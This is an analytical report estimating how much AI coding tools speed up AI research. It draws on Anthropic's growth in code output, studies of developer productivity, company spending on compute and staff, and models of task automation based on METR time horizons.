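In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to calculate what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies for research. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree. He estimates "researcher uplift", where an uplift of 3 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher three times as fast at everything. He assumes that AI helps only with coding, which should, if anything, make his estimate too low.

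Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI. If coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, the uplift is

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

M is the increase in code and β is the share of researchers' time that coding used to take. Kwa set β to one-half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The choice matters a lot, since the uplift would be 2 if coding had taken a third of researchers' time and 4 if it had taken two-thirds.

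The elasticity of substitution matters much less. In this calculation σ measures how well more code makes up for less of a researcher's other work. If AI makes coding g times as fast and researchers divide their time in the most productive way, the CES function gives

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ/U^(σ−1)

Nobody has measured g at Anthropic, but M is 8. So for each value of σ, we can find the g that would produce eight times the code, and then calculate the uplift.

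| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

With σ at 0.5, additional code soon adds little, so researchers spend most of the time they save on other work. They would write eight times as much code only if coding had become 23 times as fast. With σ at 2, they spend most of their day coding, so coding only has to become 4.8 times as fast. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases, 2.75 with σ at 0.5 and 2.91 with σ at 2, because the larger speed-up applies to fewer hours of coding.

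The agreement is partly luck, because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), the value of M at which σ has, to a first approximation, no effect on the answer. If code output rose a hundredfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.8 at σ = 0.5, 10 at σ = 1 and 26 at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5 the uplift could never exceed 4, however fast coding became. It is therefore reasonable to estimate the present uplift from the eightfold figure, but that estimate is a poor basis for predicting the next one.

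Kwa also uses the table to narrow down σ. He thinks coding has become less than 23 times as fast and still takes more than 17 per cent of researchers' time, which would put σ at 0.5 or above. The estimate of time depends on what counts as coding, because Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct Claude and review what it writes. If those hours count, more than 17 per cent is easy to believe, but the time they spend typing code themselves may be close to zero. In either case, this σ measures how well one part of a researcher's job can replace another, not how well research labour can replace experiment compute.

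### What the additional code is worth

So far, every line of code has counted equally. But AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick chart, more than work on high-stakes code, such as code that controls an expensive training run. Kwa therefore separates low-stakes and high-stakes code, with a σ of 0.5 between them, and assumes that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code.

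If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code, eight times the code implies speed-ups of 22.6 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code. Researchers would now spend about three-quarters of their coding time on high-stakes code, where AI helps less. They would produce 11.8 times as much low-stakes code and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code, an average of 8. But the two kinds are complements, so the scarcer one counts for more and the value of the code rises only 6.2-fold. The uplift is the square root of that, or 2.49. If low-stakes code used to take from 30 to 90 per cent of coding time, the uplift lies between 2.66 and 2.33.

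AI systems may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (range 1.2 to 2.6) on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. If the same applied at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be 4.4-fold and the uplift would fall to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that padding explains much of the recent growth. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level. That figure rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after.

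A harder problem is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. In a more useful example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on it, so the company gained fixes it had previously judged not worth the effort, rather than saving four years of labour.

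People may also write code with AI because they enjoy it. Developers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, but the result is a reason to doubt that people always spend their time where it helps research most.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value. There would then be roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and if half of working time goes to coding, the uplift would be only 1.6. Kwa thinks effects this large are unlikely and estimates an uplift of about 2.5. He adds that AI probably helps with other work too. If it made that work just 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Only Anthropic has the data to determine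 how much of its new code is useful, so an uplift of about 1.5 to 3 seems compatible with the eightfold increase in code.

### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace of progress?

Anthropic assessed its overall pace of AI progress in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. As Kwa quotes it, the card called the acceleration "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". Anthropic said the acceleration came mainly from carrying out engineering work and much less from research judgement. It has not published the method behind this assessment.

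The assessment is compatible with an uplift above 2, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, in which research speed is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed requires an uplift of about 3.5. The card also came out too early to reflect the eightfold figure. In the first quarter of 2026, the increase in code was 5.8-fold, which by the same steps makes research 1.6 times as fast.

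Greenblatt's formula assumes that σ between labour and compute is 1. At σ = 0.71, with the same weights, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.68 times as fast instead of 1.77. That difference is too small for Anthropic's finding to show which σ is right.

Total research input can also more than double before AI's contribution alone amounts to a doubling. Kwa imagines that Anthropic's compute grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. By the formula, the company's effective research input would then be about five times its original level, but AI's contribution would only just have reached a factor of two.

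### More code and finished software elsewhere

Studies of other programmers can follow code further, until it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. Drawing the comparison group from the previous year reduced the risk that its members were also using AI without the researchers knowing.

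Code autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. The gains were much smaller at later stages of production.

| Output per developer | With all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
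| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a chain of CES functions. At each stage, developers combine the output of the previous stage with further work, such as reviewing changes or preparing a release. The results fit a σ of 0.25 between that output and the further work. If 1 per cent more code initially raised the next stage's output by half a per cent, unlimited code alone could raise it by at most 26 per cent.

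In Kwa's formulas, a σ of 0.25 would mean that coding at Anthropic had become about 270 times as fast and now took 1.5 per cent of researchers' time. That is hard to believe, but the two estimates describe different things. Kwa lets researchers move to whatever work is most valuable, whereas Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at later stages fixed when they trace how a gain carries through to those stages. People who can move from writing code to reviewing it will get more out of AI than a σ of 0.25 suggests.

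The table is still a reason for caution about Anthropic's number, because lines of code grew far more than anything else in it. Part of that growth comes from the way the study averages. A developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200, and AI had larger effects on less active developers. But releases probably understate the gain, since a version with ten new features counts the same as a version with one. To see whether people used the additional software, Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

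*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single software company. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the 802 developers' output before and after each began using it, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change that month to remove company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. Output rose about 12 per cent when developers started using the tools, and rose further as they kept using them. Two stricter methods give increases of only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is statistically significant.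 He and colleagues think those methods attribute too much of the steep rise in early 2026 to company-wide trends rather than AI. Developers who were getting more done may also have used AI more, so the true effect is uncertain.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase did not come just from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the company handed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, although this measure would not detect code that works today but is hard to maintain.

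At Anthropic too, human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before engineers merge them. According to Anthropic's own analysis, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website claude.ai. A low σ between writing and reviewing limits output only while people have to do the reviewing. Later stages of AI research, such as running a large experiment, are harder to hand over to AI, and neither study of programmers includes them.

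### Growth spurts

When AI speeds up only part of the work, progress can accelerate for a while and then slow down again. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They divide AI software into two algorithms, of which AI improves only the second. If a company needs both and their compute costs add, overall efficiency, A, follows from the efficiencies of the two parts:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

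For example, in one common kind of training, a model first writes many answers and then learns from the good ones. Suppose learning uses 20 units of compute and writing uses 80, and AI systems find ways to reduce only the compute used for writing. Suppose also that when overall efficiency doubles, the writing step improves twice as fast, because more efficient training produces better AI researchers.

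| Cost of learning | Cost of writing answers | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

At first, growth speeds up without any additional chips or people, as it would in a self-sustaining acceleration. Growth peaks when the two steps cost the same. By the last row, AI is improving the writing step more than four times as fast as at the start, but that step is only a ninth of the total cost, so overall growth is slower than it was at the start. Efficiency cannot exceed 5 unless AI also improves the learning step.

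A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check and least with new model designs.

Anthropic's jump from 2.5 to 8 times the code within two quarters could therefore be the start of a lasting acceleration or a brief one. In the example, the two look the same until the step that AI improves has fallen to half the cost. To tell them apart earlier, a company would have to track which parts of its research AI is making cheaper and how much it still spends on the rest.

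## What AI companies' spending on staff and compute implies

A company that spends twice as much on research compute as on researchers presumably believes that 1 per cent more compute would help about twice as much as 1 per cent more staff. Ho and Whitfill, and later Cunningham and colleagues, used this reasoning to estimate whether better software could keep AI progress accelerating without more chips. Both calculations suggest it could not at present, but both are sensitive to figures that nobody outside the companies knows well.

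### Cost shares and small changes

Suppose a company spends $200 million a year on research compute and $100 million on researchers. If the last dollar it spent on compute added more to research than the last dollar it spent on pay, it could get more research for the same money by buying more chips and hiring fewer people. A cost-minimising company shifts money until the last dollar adds the same amount in either use. If this company has done that, 1 per cent more compute adds twice as much research as 1 per cent more staff, because the compute costs $2 million and the staff cost $1 million.

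In the CES formula, 1 per cent more of both inputs raises research effort by 1 per cent. Compute makes up two-thirds of costs, so two-thirds of that gain must come from compute and one-third from staff. Raising compute alone by 1 per cent therefore raises research effort by two-thirds of 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues prove that cost shares give these percentages for any number of inputs. They add that even if a company minimises costs badly, its spending still reflects what it believes each input is worth.

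Spending is a worse guide when a company cannot buy as much as it wants. In the prospectus for its planned IPO, Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and links its recent finances to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the company in the example would pay double for more chips today, its compute is worth four times as much to it as its staff. One per cent more compute would then raise research effort by 0.8 per cent instead of 0.67.

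Cost shares can be used to estimate how small changes in today's inputs would affect research effort, but they do not reveal σ, because the same budget is consistent with different values of σ. If compute is two-thirds of spending, 10 per cent more labour raises research effort by 3.1 per cent when σ is 0.5 and by 3.3 per cent when σ is 2. A hundredfold rise in labour multiplies effort by 1.5 when σ is 0.5 and by 16 when σ is 2.

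### What the companies spend

Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on training and research compute is based on press reports about documents prepared for investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. It then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million.

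Much of that was spent on GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. The true share could easily be half or double the estimate, but most of the $5 billion must have gone to something other than final training runs.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the family of models it belongs to, the share would be about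 12 per cent.

Experiments account for only part of the compute used outside final training runs, because companies also use it to generate training data and to train models they never release. Companies also use their chips more fully during final runs, so experiments make up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

Figures on staff spending are harder to find. The table combines Epoch AI's breakdown for three companies with the $700 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on salaries in 2024.

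| Company and period | Research and development compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $0.7 billion (salaries only) | 88% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (press reports) | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least 59% |

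The Chinese companies' compute shares are close to Ho and Whitfill's guess of two-thirds, the middle of their range of 59 to 75 per cent. These shares may be somewhat too low, since the staff figures include people who do no research and Z.ai's compute figure leaves out hardware the company owns. OpenAI's share is probably too high because it ignores pay in stock. It also depends on what counts as research, and would fall from 88 to 59 per cent if it included only the $1 billion that OpenAI booked as research compute.

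Anthropic's prospectus has since provided audited totals, but they do not settle the question. The company spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The remaining $5.3 billion includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, which leaves $3.8 billion for staff and everything else, well above the $2.9 billion in the earlier press reports.

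Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. All other costs, including marketing and fees to partners, came to about $8 billion. If all of that had gone to researchers, compute would make up 42 per cent of combined spending on the two. The only part that certainly went to staff is the $2.2 billion of pay in shares reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Counting only that would put compute's share at 73 per cent.

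Even these wide limits are uncertain, because Anthropic has not yet recorded most of the share-based pay it has promised its employees. It expects to record another $26.8 billion over the next few years. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a headcount of about 5,300, so this is roughly $5 million per employee. The amount that counts as research cost in any one year depends partly on accounting.

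The shares may also be changing quickly. Epoch AI estimates, based on a projection, that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. There is no comparable figure for its spending on staff.

### Ho and Whitfill: one-third of the returns

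Ho and Whitfill used cost shares to work out how fast AI software would improve if only labour grew. They first estimated the returns to research, r, in two ways.

In the first, they measured research effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing, and compared its growth with the growth of efficiency in each field. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at these values and with no other bottleneck, full automation would speed up AI progress tenfold within about a year and a half.

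The second way uses OpenAI's staff and compute after late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, compute grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and efficiency by 1.1, which corresponds to a tripling. The growth of research effort is the average of the two inputs' growth, weighted by their cost shares:

(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15

Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

These values of r give the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If compute stays fixed and σ is 1, doubling labour raises effort by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so efficiency doubles only a third as many times. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide every r by three. The paper-based estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, and the one from OpenAI's inputs falls to 0.32. All are below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration, so the data imply a slowdown instead of the tenfold speed-up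 they imply without a compute bottleneck.

The underlying estimates are weak. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which came from computer vision. Figures for OpenAI's staff and compute leave out the academic work that the company learned from. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. But r would have to be 3 for the returns to labour to reach 1, which would mean that total effort grew by only about 44 per cent a year while efficiency tripled each year.

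Compute's share of costs matters as much as r. If r is 1.9, the returns to labour exceed 1 when that share is below 47 per cent. The share is far higher at MiniMax and Z.ai, but Anthropic's accounts are consistent with a share below 47 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the calculation applies today's cost share to a company with far more labour, which is correct only if σ is exactly 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. After a hundredfold rise in labour, 1 per cent more labour would raise research effort by 0.83 per cent if σ were 2, but by only 0.005 per cent if σ were 0.5. An r of 1.2 would be just enough to sustain an acceleration if σ were 2, but no plausible r would be enough if σ were 0.5. Davidson's objection to Whitfill and Wu also applies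 here. If better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers, there is no reason to divide by three.

### Cunningham and colleagues: research effort per point of capability

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether an acceleration could already be under way while people still do much of the research. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add research effort, and the effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

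r × (effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Across models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. They assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more compute, so raising it by one point without more compute takes algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient.

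When r is 1, a company that has made its algorithms 15 per cent more efficient needs 15 per cent more research effort to keep improving them at the same rate, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress speeds up if a model that scores one point higher adds more research effort than that. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

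Nobody has measured that gain directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the fourfold increase in output that Anthropic's employees reported in early 2026, and assume that AI had no clear effect on the employees' productivity when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research would have had to become almost 12 times as productive.

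Each of the numbers is open to doubt. To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely, partly because some cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The table shows the values of r that these estimates imply if research effort triples every year.

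| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | First stage of training | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All of training | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the reported gain of 9 per cent would already be enough. The assumed growth in effort excludes the inference compute companies use for research, because its share of spending is unknown. If that compute is already a substantial and fast-growing part of the budget, effort is growing faster than assumed and r is lower.

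The 6.5-point figure holds only if algorithms and compute are interchangeable. If new algorithms help mainly in larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms might raise capability much less once compute stops growing. If they raised capability half as much, the threshold would double to 31 per cent. The index is also a rough measure of research ability. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score but does not lead on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

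The fourfold gain is the least reliable figure in this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The Anthropic employees were also describing work with Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. Most importantly, they reported how much more people produced, and people are only one input to research. If labour's cost share is one-third and σ is 1, quadrupling labour raises research effort 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent for each of the 16 points.

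However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged about 17 per cent a point over those eight (on the logarithmic scale that the condition uses), enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

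Anthropic has since reported that its engineers each contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, up from eight times in the second quarter, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If coding originally took half of researchers' time, Kwa's formula implies that this increase would make them 3.7 times as productive if σ between coding and other work is 0.5, 6.7 times if it is 1, and 12 times if it is 2. With eight times the code, the three estimates were almost the same. The code may also be less useful per line, and newer models score higher on the index, which raises the total gain needed.

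Cost shares provide a check on the result that doesn't rely on employees' impressions. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute implies that a model one point better is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old one. The gain in research effort is that percentage times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For a 15 per cent gain, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. At the lower estimate, even spending the whole budget would produce a gain just under 15 per cent.

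This check is limited because its estimates of what a better model is worth come from two studies of different tasks and earlier models. It also assumes that enough copies of a weaker model can always replace a better one. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little. If a new model can do research that no number of older ones could, a point on the index may be worth much more than 30 per cent.

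### Experiments that could measure σ

Cunningham and colleagues propose estimating σ directly by having AI companies give teams randomised amounts of both research labour and experiment compute. This trial would be expensive, so they suggest two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of hiring people, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

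Estimating σ requires knowing the gain from doubling both inputs, as well as the gain from doubling each alone. At σ = 1, the gain from doubling both equals the two separate gains multiplied together. It is larger if the inputs are complements and smaller if they are substitutes. A forum commenter guessed that Anthropic's output would rise 1.5-fold with twice the researchers and 1.18-fold with twice the chips. Those gains multiply to 1.77, so σ is 1 if doubling both would also raise output 1.77-fold. If doubling both would double output, the same guesses imply a σ of about 0.46.

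Managers would have to answer very precisely, however. The table shows the correct answers in the CES formula when compute's share is two-thirds.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 times the effort | 1.50 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 1.59 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 1.30 times | 1.63 times | 2 times |

A manager's estimate that twice as many researchers would produce a quarter more progress is almost no evidence about σ. A trial that only doubled real teams' resources would have the same problem, because research output varies a lot between projects.

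AI labour could therefore make such a trial more informative as well as cheaper. A company cannot easily give a team a hundred times as many people, but it may be able to give it a hundred times as many AI agents while holding its experiment compute fixed. At that ratio, the predicted results differ more than tenfold between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2. However, today's agents may run out of good ideas long before they run out of compute. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR saw their progress level off after a few thousand dollars had been spent. A disappointing result could then reflect the agents' limitations, and σ might be higher for better agents.

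Ho and Whitfill would also test directly how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. Only a few companies have enough compute to do the first test at full scale, which would require a training run of the largest size.

Some existing work comes close to these proposals. The five researchers interviewed in 2024 answered a version of the managers' question, but only for a 900-fold increase in labour. METR's speedrun test measured what AI agents achieve with a given budget, but it did not vary labour and compute separately. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside leading AI companies as future work.

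Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Those reports would replace the guessed cost share of two-thirds with an actual figure.

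## Automating the remaining tasks fast enough: two models of 2026

With 90 per cent of research tasks automated and σ at 0.5, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output only 100-fold. But AI systems keep taking over more tasks, and each newly automated task raises that ceiling. Two papers from 2026 model how quickly the remaining tasks must be automated for AI progress to keep accelerating. Tadepalli studies AI research with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed staff. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study several research fields in which advances in one help the others, in an economy that can pay for more research as it grows.

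### More tasks and more labour

In the usual equation for AI progress, research effort is a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI systems do on those tasks per unit of inference compute. A model that writes better code than the last one counts as more efficient, because AI could already write code, while a model that can plan a research project for the first time counts as more capable.

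The table shows why both matter. It gives research output at σ = 0.5, as a multiple of what the staff produced without AI.

| AI labour, relative to the staff's | 50% of tasks automated | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| 10,000 times | 4.0 | 99 | 5,050 |

When people still have to do half the tasks, a thousandfold rise in AI labour raises output only from 3.6 to 4. Automating 99 per cent of tasks instead of 90 adds nothing if AI labour stays at 10 times the staff's, because staff and AI systems together supply 11 times the original labour, and dividing it differently among the tasks cannot produce more than that.

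To turn this into conditions for acceleration, let A be efficiency, and suppose that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks as A rises:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

If μ is 0.5, for example, the human share halves when AI systems become four times as efficient. Research output, R, then has two limits. One is total labour, which eventually grows in proportion to A because the AI systems come to outnumber the staff. The other is the ceiling set by the human tasks, which grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, R grows at the slower of these two rates.

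The growth rate of efficiency is θA^(φ−1)R^λ, so it keeps rising only if R^λ grows faster than A^(1−φ). Both limits have to rise fast enough for that, which gives two conditions:

r_E = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)(1 − φ)) > 1

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the returns to research from earlier sections, applied to the cost of running AI researchers. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r_E is below 1, the AI workforce grows too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find, however many tasks it can do. If r_C is below 1, even an ever larger AI workforce is eventually held back by the work people still have to do.

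Explosive growth requires full automation in Aghion, Jones and Jones's model. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but progress can still explode if the share of tasks they do shrinks fast enough.

The conditions describe the long run, so meeting them does not mean that progress will accelerate soon. If r_E is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, progress starts to accelerate only once AI systems supply about 93 per cent of all research labour. Before that, making them 1 per cent more efficient adds too little to total research labour to accelerate progress. Even after that, if λ is 1, efficiency would have to improve a thousandfold for its growth rate to rise by slightly more than half.

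### How much work a longer time horizon automates

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has catalogued its own research in 378 categories but released only overall shares. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon, a measure developed by METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

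In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729 for the latter. METR explained in a note on the method's limitations that the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace with a 50 per cent success rate, not how long the model can work on its own, and that models usually finish much faster than people.

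To convert horizons into a share of work, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He also assumes that the hours of work in longer tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), where the tail index k is 1.31 in his baseline. If a company has 1,000 hours of work in tasks longer than four hours, about 400 of those hours are in tasks longer than eight hours, and about 160 are in tasks longer than 16. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60 per cent of the remaining hours of work.

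In METR's data since 2023, the horizon doubles every 131 days. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if compute were fixed. Using an estimate by Whitfill and two colleagues, Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software, which alone would double the horizon about every 285 days. The human share would then fall by 69 per cent a year. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling on research output would rise about 20-fold a year, while research staff grew only 2.4-fold a year in the historical data. The capability returns are therefore 3.45, well above 1.

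The weakest number here is probably k. It comes from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Research projects can take months, but METR has timed few people on anything longer than a working day. The lack of very long tasks may reflect what METR could afford to test, in which case the true k is lower. If Tadepalli instead fits the distribution to tasks of an hour or more, k falls to 0.52 and each doubling automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work. A study of open-source developers gives a k of 1.87, or 73 per cent per doubling, but METR had asked them to choose tasks of at most two hours.

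The horizon trend is uncertain too. METR's estimate of the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019 and 89 days measured from 2024. When METR changed its set of tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which leading models improved during 2025. Correcting a modelling mistake also lowered METR's estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR's progress report for February 2026 described even the newer set as "nearly saturated".

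A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for work that a company wants to hand over entirely to AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons at 80 per cent success were about five times shorter. Tadepalli replies that the choice of success rate does not affect his growth rates, because both horizons double equally fast, but k depends on where in the distribution one starts. At 80 per cent success, Opus 4.5's horizon would be about an hour, so 0.52 might be a better value than 1.31 for the next couple of doublings.

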